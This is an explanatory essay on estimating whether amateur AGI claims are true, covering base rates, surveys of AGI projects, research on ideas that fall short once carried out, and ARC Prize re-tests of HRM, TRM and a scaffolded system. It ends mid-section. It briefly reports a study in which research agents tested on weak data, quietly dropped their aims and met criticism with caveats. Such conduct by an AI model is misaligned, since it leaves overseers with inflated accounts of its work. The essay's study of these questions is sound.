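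The first commenter then reread FinalState's post and realized they had misread a phrase about an "academic network" as meaning that a university supported the project. FinalState apparently had no such support. For a homebrew project, the commenter wanted to lower the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude. That would put it between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000, a larger change than fifty failures had caused.

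The cases in a narrow reference class resemble the new one more closely than those in a broad class, but there may be only a handful of them. The best class to use also changes over time. Everyone counted in the thread worked without today's base models, so their failures are weaker evidence about a hobbyist who starts from a capable language model. If that hobbyist claims only to have improved the model's score on one benchmark, failed AGI projects are a poor comparison, since some independent developers have made such claims and been right.

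Some commenters also doubted that FinalState was sincere. One put the chance that he was above 40%, and noted that this hardly affected the estimate of his chance of success. Even if insincere claimants never succeed, being certain of his sincerity would make success at most 2.5 times as likely. Another believed he had already admitted to being a troll, but someone else found the supposed admission ambiguous.

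### Working is not the same as destroying the world

The 2% was an estimate of the chance that FinalState would finish an AGI within a year. The person who replied that this was far too high was judging a different event. They compared 2% with the chance they would once have given to EURISKO, an early self-improving program, destroying the world, and added that few worlds would have the names of homebrew projects "carved on their tombstones".

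Both numbers could be right. If FinalState had a 2% chance of finishing and a finished program had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the world, the chance of destruction would be 2 in 10 million. Whoever wrote the reply may have thought that any working AGI would very probably be catastrophic, in which case the low number would also apply to finishing. But a reader can't tell, because the reply gives one probability for two events.

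Other commenters judged claims of progress separately from claims of danger. One said that AGI was ill defined and saw an "infinitesimally small" chance of a program that would improve itself fast enough to be dangerous. Another thought it much more plausible that FinalState would fail to build AGI but find a better algorithm for a specific task, such as recognising written characters. Someone could consider that a partial success without expecting a catastrophe.

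The possibility of catastrophe also complicates the track record. If a working AGI would have killed everyone, anyone alive to count would see only failures, whatever the true success rate. A commenter raised this problem using the sunrise, the traditional example for Laplace's rule. The commenter argued that people who would have died if the sun had failed to rise can't simply count past sunrises, but didn't know how to correct the rule. Someone replied that anyone who knew enough about the sun to worry about this had better evidence than a count.

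A simple correction is to calculate how likely the fifty failures are, given that the observers are still alive. If every success is fatal, the failures provide no evidence and the estimate stays at the uniform prior's 50%. If only one success in ten is fatal, the estimate after fifty failures rises from 1.9% to 2.1%. The correction is large only for someone who already believes that nearly every working AGI would kill everyone.

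### A thousand claimants

A probability that is negligible for one project may matter when there are many. If N independent projects each have the same chance p of success, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is very small, the chance that at least one of N projects succeeds is close to N × p. For a thousand projects, each with a 2 in 10 million chance, that is about 1 in 5,000. At the higher estimate of 2%, a thousand projects would produce about twenty working AGIs, so 2% can't be right for every hobbyist if a thousand have tried and none has succeeded.

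One reader in the thread also confused one project's chance of success with the chance that any project would succeed. A commenter had accepted a chance of around 1 in 10 million for an internet user known only to be interested in AGI and willing to work hard on it. For a person picked at random from everyone online, the commenter's upper limit was 1 in 10 billion over the next decade. The reader took "random person" to mean "some strange person", and so thought the question was whether at least one such stranger would succeed. The reader found 1 in 10 billion ridiculously low for that.

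The sum also holds only if the projects are independent. A thousand hobbyists who wrap the same base model in much the same scaffold will tend to succeed or fail together. If they are all building exactly the same thing, the chance that at least one succeeds falls back to 2 in 10 million.

One commenter argued that the Singularity Institute, which existed to prevent dangerous AGI, should not try to stop FinalState, because suppressing so implausible a project would have far greater downsides than ignoring it. The commenter also compared the situation to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger tries to extract a concession by threatening an enormous harm that they have only a tiny chance of being able to carry out. Anyone known to give in to such threats will receive more of them. In his post, Karnofsky rejected the related argument that even an infinitesimal chance of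 the institute being right would justify donating to it.

Considering a thousand claimants together doesn't weaken the case against suppression, because stopping a thousand people is roughly a thousand times as burdensome as stopping one. But it does strengthen the case for measures that cover everyone at once, such as safeguards in a base model that many of the projects use.

### What careless builders are evidence of

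In the reply that mentioned EURISKO, the writer also said that people like FinalState matter for a different reason. They believe they are about to create an AGI, yet they don't stop or take serious precautions. The writer took this as evidence about human nature, and so about what more capable builders would do.

Another commenter asked whether such people were "in any way a representative sample of normal humans". Someone who announces a nearly finished AGI on a forum is probably unusually overconfident, and people who took the danger seriously may have given up the project or never mentioned it. The first author had heard this used to argue that future AGI scientists would be more sensible than present ones, and gave it little weight. Some of the researchers had millions of dollars and seemed competent in other ways, and their investors kept funding them even while saying they expected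 human-level AI. A third participant doubted that hobbyists' carelessness was good evidence about people with a far better chance of succeeding, but thought there was stronger evidence elsewhere that people would not take precautions.

The dispute is about sampling, so a systematic list of AGI projects is more useful than evidence from one forum user. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), published for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, was the first such list and contained 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72.

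Most of that increase came from better searching. For the first survey, Baum had looked through scholarly publications, conference proceedings and the web. The second added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers. These new methods turned up 26 of the 39 projects that weren't on the old list. Many had already existed in 2017, and the revised count for that year was at least 70. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, though a project counted as active if it had just one visible update in three years, even a blog post.

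Most of the projects were small. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's part-time hobby. Only four had about fifty or more, among them OpenAI and the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind. The list left out groups that worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI.

| Public position on AGI safety, 2020 | Projects |
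|---|---|
| Dedicated safety work | 18 |
| Acknowledged the issue, no dedicated work | 12 |
| Dismissed the concern | 4 |
| No position found | 38 |

Only a quarter of the projects had visible safety work, which gives some support to the view that carelessness extends beyond eccentrics on forums. Of the 42 projects based purely in companies, 19 at least acknowledged the issue, as did 5 of the 13 based purely in universities. Two of the companies, Monad and Susaro, mentioned possible risks but considered them implausible if AGI is built correctly, much as FinalState did. The largest group, 38 projects, stated no position, but Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that some of these may work on safety without saying so in public. The people on the list also chose to build AGI, so their behavior doesn't show what people in general would do.

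The survey found another 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI or something related but showed little or no work on it. Most were small companies with profiles on Crunchbase or GitHub. Some may have been working in private, and others may have used the term to attract attention. Fitzgerald and colleagues left them out of the 72. Someone estimating how often AGI announcements come true would have to include them, because leaving out projects that showed little or no work makes the record look better than it is.

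Even the full list can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the survey did not assess technical progress. The survey relied mainly on searches in English and describes 72 as a lower bound. Chatbots have since made white papers much easier to produce, so the number of claimants is probably much higher now.

Laplace's rule can be tried on the 72 real projects in the list. Suppose that OpenAI's current systems count as AGI and that no other project has succeeded. The rule then gives a new project like those on the list a 2/74, or 2.7%, chance of success. For a new project like the thirty small ones, none of which has succeeded, it gives 1/32, or 3.1%. The small projects have the worse record but get the higher estimate, only because they have fewer failures to outweigh the uniform prior. With a Beta(0.01, 1) prior, the estimates are 1.4% for the whole list and 0.03% for the small projects.

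## Experiments on how untried ideas fare when carried out

To find out how often claims come true, someone has to try the ideas behind them and measure the results. Almost nobody has done this for announcements of AGI, but researchers have done it for smaller ideas in AI. Most of those ideas turned out worse than they had looked on paper, and the studies give some reasons why.

### Ratings before and after the work

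Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with research proposals that experts had already rated on paper. Human experts had written some, and a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models. The team recruited 43 experienced researchers, let them choose topics they knew, and assigned each a proposal at random without revealing who or what had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their proposals. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know who or what had written the proposals, scored the projects from 1 to 10.

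| Average score | On paper | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, 19 human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, 24 model-written ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, model-written ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model-written ideas were rated higher than the human ideas before they were carried out, but their ratings fell far more afterward. The difference in the size of the drop is statistically significant. The model-written ideas ended up rated below the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance. On the effectiveness scale, 3 means mostly level with existing methods and 5 means small or inconsistent gains, so the average idea from either source improved little or not at all on existing methods.

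Ratings of the ideas on paper also hardly predicted which ones would do well when carried out. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the model-written ones, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. Disagreement among reviewers may be part of the reason, since it lowers any such correlation.

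Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. One called a proposal worthy of acceptance "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, high running costs and methods that barely beat a simpler prompt. Readers of an AGI white paper make the same assumption when they discuss the system's economic effects before asking whether it works.

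The researchers also found faults that the earlier reviews had missed. One model-written proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Another idea was so vague that the person assigned to it would have had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues dropped it from the study. Six model-written proposals included evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six does not change the main result.

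Prompting ideas are modest and easy to test, so the study can't be used to estimate how often AGI designs would succeed. It does support the earlier suspicion that chatbots have made a good description weaker evidence that an idea is good, because even specialists rated the model-written proposals higher than the results justified.

### Guessing the winner

Someone who can't run a design might ask an expert whether it would beat the alternatives. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well experts make such predictions. They took pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on at least three benchmarks, and wrote descriptions without the results. For 45 pairs about language models, panels of five specialists voted on which method had won. The majority was right on 22 (48.9%), which is about chance. The best specialist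 on each topic, whom the team picked after seeing the answers, reached only 60%. Ineffective methods that used a lot of mathematics often misled the specialists.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the larger set. The scoring was stricter for models than for the specialists, who answered each pair once. A model's answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

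The papers themselves reported which method won, so the system may partly have learned what authors tend to report. A cleaner test used 33 unpublished comparisons from projects that recruited researchers had carried out. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for such comparisons can match or beat leading general-purpose ones. The paper doesn't show how much this helps people choose projects.

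Despite these results, experts may still be able to refute an AGI claim. Each pair consisted of two methods that researchers had built and tested, and choosing between those is much harder than rejecting a six-node tree of height eight. But when a design has no visible faults, an expert's hunch that it will beat its rivals is weak evidence. The same is probably true of the second opinion that eggsyntax told authors to get from a fresh chatbot, at least with the 2025 models in this test.

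### Claimed gains that shrank

Some claims shrink even though their authors ran experiments. An *optimizer* is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, during training. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW, and many papers have announced replacements that train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned the settings of every optimizer separately and defined the gain as:

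speed-up = training data AdamW needs ÷ training data the new optimizer needs

Both amounts are the data needed to reach the same prediction error. If AdamW needs 14 billion words and its rival needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. That was the largest speed-up the team found, in the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up from the best optimizers was only about 1.1. Models of that size trained with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. The formula also doesn't count computing time. Optimizers like Muon do extra calculations that can make each step up to 10% longer even in a good implementation, so a speed-up of 1.1 in data may save almost no time.

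#### Weak baselines

A *baseline* is the existing method that researchers compare a new one with. Several of the optimizer papers had trained their baseline, AdamW, with settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues made a small model train up to twice as fast by changing only one of those settings, the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 setting may therefore be no faster than AdamW with the right learning rate. The inventors of Soap, another alternative, had tuned their baseline separately, and the speed-up they claimed, 1.4 times, was the closest to the re-test's result.

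Weak baselines are also a problem outside research on optimizers. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to build simple methods for 36 scientific prediction tasks. On 12 of them, the typical simple method matched or beat the published deep learning system. A hobbyist who compares an elaborate scaffold with a bare model given a one-line prompt has probably chosen a weak baseline too. A fairer baseline would give the bare model a good prompt and as many attempts as the scaffold gets.

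#### Small scale

The speed-ups shrank as the models grew. The team trained no model above 1.2 billion parameters, but projects that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. However, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, chose a variant of Muon. Even so, a gain reported from one small model may not hold in larger ones.

#### Missing details

Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up, had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters when the training data was properly shuffled. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. A reader could hardly have found this flaw in a description of the algorithm.

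The *Transformer*, the design behind most current language models, has attracted hundreds of proposed improvements. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), an early re-test, rebuilt dozens of them in one shared program and found that most did not meaningfully help. Those that did were usually minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that same program. The last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the surrounding code. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied said the versions were correct.

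#### Selective reporting

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. Their paper also explains how a false gain can appear without dishonesty. Suppose that all 19 changes are useless, and that a researcher accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time. Then:

chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

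If a researcher tests many changes and publishes only the one that passed by luck, the reported gain will vanish in the next run. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5% significance threshold by 19 to account for 19 comparisons. Two changes passed at 1.2 billion parameters, but one of them, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion.

The paper's title is more pessimistic than its results. Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, when chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result. Seven promising changes also finished training at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline there. That baseline was run only once, so an unusually poor run would have made all seven look better than they were, but their margins were more than four times the variation between baseline runs at the smaller size. Several of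 these changes probably help a little.

A re-test can also underestimate an idea. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every change, which puts changes that need different settings at a disadvantage. Their version of HyperConnections did badly, but it omitted part of the original design. The method's inventors had also reported benefits in a model more than 200 times as large as the largest in the re-test.

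Selective reporting is easiest when attempts take little effort. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues describe an AI-generated paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. The system's developers started with 256 candidates and picked three by hand to submit, one of which was accepted. Someone told only that the system wrote an accepted paper would badly overestimate how often it succeeds.

### What coding agents have changed

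People who couldn't program used to have a good excuse for publishing an idea only as a description. Now they can ask a *coding agent*, a language model with software that lets it write and run programs, to implement the idea. Whether a missing implementation should count against a claim therefore depends on how good these agents are.

In 2025, AI agents were still poor at reproducing research from a text. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a leading conference and asked them to reproduce the results without seeing the original code. The best agent averaged 21% under a detailed marking scheme that gave partial credit. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. The agents also needed clarifications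 from each paper's original authors, so even highly rated papers leave things out, and a hobbyist's white paper probably leaves out more.

Agents score much higher on a newer test, although the scores aren't directly comparable because it uses different papers from many disciplines. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% partial credit on 93 tasks but got above 90% on only 13. Agents can now do much of the work of reproducing a typical paper but seldom all of it.

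Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help and spent less than half of the money, but the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and answered criticism by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

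Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Newer models may also do better. The split between engineering and judgement is still useful for thinking about claims made for systems that exist only as designs. A design already supplies the idea, so an agent building a first version mainly has to do the engineering. Designing a fair test and admitting that an approach has failed take the kind of judgement the agents lacked. An observer should therefore check a validation report with particular care if the agent that wrote it also built the system.

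#### How much a missing test should count

The imaginary programmer's project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Suppose that, before coding agents, 80% of authors with sound designs and 95% of authors with unsound ones published without a successful test. Learning that the project had no such test would have lowered its chance only to about 1 in 1,190. Now suppose that agents have cut the figure for sound designs to 20%. The figure for unsound designs stays at 95%, because easier programming doesn't make a bad design pass a fair test. Learning that the project has no successful test would now lower its chance to about 1 in 4,700.

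These percentages are invented, but the direction is plausible. When tests were hard to run, people had to go without them whether their designs were good or bad. Now that testing is easy, people with good designs have less reason to skip it. A missing test counts most against claims about software that runs on an existing base model, such as the programmer's memory module, which an agent could quickly build and try on invented conversations.

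Code alone has lost value as evidence for the same reason white papers have, so an observer should look for the result of a fair test.

An outsider who asks an agent to build someone else's design should expect the agent to fail even if the design is sound. GPT-6 Astra passed the 90% mark on about 14% of the PaperBenchX tasks. If an agent would succeed with 14% of sound designs and no unsound ones, a failed attempt lowers the chance that the design is sound from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,160. A successful attempt would be much stronger evidence than a failed one.

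### When a missing test proves little

Some designs need more computing power than their designers can afford, and a coding agent doesn't change that. The price of testing a design depends on the claim being tested. Each of Zhao and colleagues' runs with 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight specialised chips, or 128 chip-hours, and each run with 3 billion took about 1,150 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $260 and the larger about $2,300. A determined hobbyist could pay for the smaller run, and perhaps for the repeats needed to rule out luck, but nobody working alone could pay for a training run the size of a leading laboratory's.

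A design may work only in large models, in which case its failure in a small one is weak evidence against it. But most of the optimizers' gains shrank as the models grew, so an author who makes this claim about a design needs a reason to expect the opposite, ideally a benefit that increases over several sizes that are affordable to test. A later section discusses how far such trends can be trusted.

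If a design depends on a chip that no one has made, its author can't be blamed for having no working version. The author may still be able to simulate a small part of the design, but a simulation leaves out whatever its programmer didn't know about the physical device.

Some people also hold back because they think their design is dangerous. Their restraint isn't evidence of whether the design works, because they would hold back even if it did, and anyone with an empty claim can give the same excuse. People who hold back can often still test a harmless part. The imaginary programmer, for instance, could measure the memory module without switching on the module that rewrites the program's code.

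## Independent tests of systems from small teams

Once a small team publishes working code, outsiders can test both the claimed score and the team's explanation for it, and may confirm one but not the other. In 2025, a much-discussed small model kept most of its claimed score on hidden puzzles, but the component its makers credited for that score contributed little.

### How ARC Prize runs its tests

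Much of the evidence comes from ARC Prize, which runs some programs written by outsiders on hidden tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task demonstrates a rule with a few pairs of grids, and the system gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sorts the tasks by who can see them.

| Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Development and self-reported scores |
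| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests | Verified scores |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Final ranking in ARC Prize's competition |

The middle group is semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test its model. The companies agree not to keep them, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time, so it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. A small gap is reassuring for a single system, but if the gap shrinks over the years across many systems, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

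ARC Prize runs each entry it verifies only once, for up to 12 hours and at a cost of up to $10,000. Its policy allows a gap between public and hidden scores of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Few entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* have been independently tested. Of the 22 results listed up to July 2026, five are on semi-private tasks, where ARC Prize runs the tests itself. The other 17 are on public tasks, where scores are self-reported.

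Three of the self-reported scores on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are 99% or higher. ARC Prize's own entry on those games, a scaffold with "maximum human intelligence built into" it, scored 95.3%. If the quoted phrase means that people supplied the knowledge needed to win, a system can get a near-perfect public score without learning much by itself. The three systems with the highest scores may be more general than the scaffold, but we can't tell from scores on public games.

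### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a program of the same name (HRM) from Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore. HRM has 27 million parameters, while even small language models often have billions. The team trained it only on puzzles and reported a score of 40.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize rounds up to 41%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, had scored 34.5%. Posts about HRM on X drew more than 4 million views.

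Wang and colleagues took their design from the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. It calculates in bursts:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. Both steps repeat, and the program then converts the slow module's state into an answer grid.

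An outer loop runs up to 16 of these bursts, each starting from where the last one ended. After each burst, the program also calculates whether to stop or continue. During training, the program compares its grid with the correct answer after every burst, so it gets many corrections on each puzzle.

As evidence for the brain analogy, the team measured how varied the activity in each module was. The slow module's figure was 2.98 times the fast module's, and a similar comparison in the mouse cortex gave 2.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was only a correlation. They also reported that HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as an ordinary Transformer. But HRM differed from that Transformer in its two modules and in its adaptive outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which had helped.

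#### The score

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks when outsiders ran the code. ARC Prize called this impressive for such a small model. Some drop from the 41% on the public tasks was expected, because the hidden tasks are harder. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the margin of error on the 32% score is about nine points either way. ARC Prize thought a model overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less.

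HRM scored 2% on 120 hidden tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of solving two or three tasks. ARC Prize did not consider that meaningful progress.

#### The explanation

ARC Prize then ran the ablations that the original paper lacked. It first replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The replacement came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With only one burst, the two did equally well. HRM also uses more compute than a Transformer of the same size, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

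The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one burst to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. ARC Prize called this loop "relatively under-documented" in the paper.

Most of the loop's benefit came during training. ARC Prize compared a model trained with one burst per puzzle to a model trained with up to 16, and allowed each only one burst on the test. The model trained with up to 16 scored more than 15 points higher because the repeated corrections during training had given it better parameters.

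HRM normally trains on 960 puzzles. These include the 400 puzzles used to test it, with their worked examples but without their answers. In another ablation, ARC Prize removed the other 560, and the public score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore learns most of what it needs for a test puzzle from that puzzle's own examples. This isn't cheating, but it falls far short of the "transformative advancement toward universal computation" that Wang and colleagues saw in their results.

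The tests partly confirmed Sapient's score but did not support its explanation for the score. The two modules may still add a few points. Sapient deserves credit for publishing its code and answering ARC Prize's questions, because outsiders could not have found the real cause otherwise.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) started from ARC Prize's ablations. Working at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the brain analogy and reduced HRM's two networks to one. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and stores a current answer and working notes. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes, and then uses the notes to update the answer. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM.

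Her paper includes ablations on very hard Sudoku puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With two separate networks | 82.4% |
| With fewer rounds of calculation | 73.7% |
| With HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The shortcut made the biggest difference. Training normally traces an error back through all the calculations that led to it. To save memory, HRM traced errors through only the last two of the six calculations in a burst. Wang and colleagues justified this with a theorem that applies once a repeated calculation has settled on a stable state. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM had probably not settled after so few steps. A graph in the HRM paper showed its states still changing, so a careful reader could have found this weakness without running anything.

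Researchers have since simplified the design further. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), for example, describes a related model that stores only one state.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists TRM as the winner of the $50,000 first prize for papers in 2025, but a paper award doesn't verify a system's score. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists TRM's ARC-AGI-2 score as 7.8% on public tasks. HRM's score on that benchmark fell from 5% to 2% when it was tested on hidden tasks, so TRM's could fall too.

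#### Where TRM's score comes from

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) analyzed a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released, and tested it on the 400 public tasks.

TRM normally answers each puzzle 1,000 times. The program rotates, flips, shifts or recolours the puzzle, collects an answer to each version, reverses the changes and picks the most common grid. The copy scored 40.00% with this voting and 29.25% with one answer to the original puzzle, a difference of 10.75 points. Voting works when wrong answers vary more than right ones. If 300 of the 1,000 answers agree on the correct grid and the other 700 are scattered among hundreds of wrong grids, the correct one wins.

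The other result is that TRM depends on puzzle identifiers. Like HRM, TRM answers using the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, without seeing the puzzle's worked examples. It has to learn during training which rule goes with which code. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the codes with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. TRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples.

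They also stopped the calculation after the first of four rounds and got 38.25%, compared with 40.50% after all four. These results come from a single copy, trained with fewer rounds than Jolicoeur-Martineau's best model, and other versions may behave differently.

### What an ablation can show about a mechanism

Using fewer rounds of calculation lowered TRM's score on Sudoku by about 14 points, but on ARC-AGI-1, one round was nearly enough. The experiments used different methods as well as different puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a new model with fewer rounds, whereas Roye-Azar and colleagues stopped an already trained model early. Extra rounds may improve what a model learns but add little once it is trained, as the outer loop did in HRM. Testing whether a part matters for learning requires removing it and training the model again.

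The fall to zero in the ablation shows that TRM depends on the puzzle code, but not that the rest of the program contributes nothing. TRM uses the code to identify which rule to apply, so even an excellent network would give the wrong answer with the wrong code.

The opposite mistake is possible when two parts do the same job. Suppose the imaginary programmer adds a memory module and a module that checks answers. The program solves 50 of 100 tasks with neither, 60 with either one alone, and 60 with both. Removing one changes nothing, so two separate ablations would make both modules look useless. The programmer would have to remove both together to see the drop from 60 to 50.

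Even after an ablation has found the part that matters, people may misunderstand how it works. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that on individual Sudoku puzzles, HRM's error usually stayed level for many steps of its outer loop and then suddenly dropped to zero. The improvement looked gradual when they averaged over many puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that HRM and other models with such loops moved steadily closer to the solution over 16 steps, while a plain Transformer stayed stuck with more than 30 wrong cells.

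Ren and Liu concluded that HRM was guessing repeatedly rather than refining its answer. If so, more and better guesses should make it more accurate. They trained HRM on easier puzzles as well as hard ones, gave it several equivalent versions of each test puzzle, and combined several saved copies of the model. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 96.9%. This supports their account, although extra attempts would probably also help a model that sometimes refined its answers successfully.

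### Johan Land's system

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land, an independent researcher, developed over several months with help from AI coding tools. ARC Prize ran the system on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where it scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best standalone model on the leaderboard when the result came out, had scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task.

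He did it with a scaffold around the laboratories' own models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For a hard puzzle, the system collects 29 attempts. Eight use the puzzle written out as text, ten use a picture of it, and eleven ask a model to write a program that transforms the grid. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks a first and a second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the two grids with the most points become the final answers. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

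Land used judges because the models often make the same mistake on hard puzzles, so a majority vote can pick a wrong answer. On one puzzle, twenty attempts produced one of two wrong grids and only one attempt produced the right grid. The judges included the right grid in their final two answers.

#### What the scaffold added

The judges contributed less to the success than this example suggests. In Land's own run on the public tasks, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. His figures imply that a simple majority vote on the same attempts would have solved 120. The judges' choices added seven, and one more came from a new answer they assembled from several failed attempts. Most of the score came from strong base models and many varied attempts.

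GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging. By itself, on its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, so Land's system gained 20 points at about 20 times the cost. Someone who cares only about accuracy may find the extra cost worthwhile.

Land could not afford a full set of ablations, because each complete run cost about $2,400. For instance, he never ran the whole system without pictures. ARC Prize's test confirms the score, but his account of which parts matter depends mainly on one public run.

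His public score was 76.1%, which was 3.2 points above the hidden score. That gap is slightly larger than ARC Prize's policy now allows. One reason for the gap may be that the data protection setting for the hidden tasks also disabled OpenAI's tools. Models could still write programs but couldn't test and revise them, so ARC Prize tested a slightly weaker version of the system on those tasks.

Poetiq, another outside developer, also improved on a laboratory's model. Land's abstract lists Gemini 3 Pro among the best standalone models, at 54.0%, but that score was achieved with Poetiq's scaffold. According to Chollet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task by itself and 54% at $31 a task with the scaffold. Large gains from scaffolds have therefore been confirmed on hidden tasks at least twice.

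The lead didn't last. Land submitted his system in December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026. Land wrote that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. In April, the developer Noemon reported 92.5% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because that score is self-reported, it is fairer to compare it with Land's 76.1%.

### What a verified score leaves open

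#### Generality

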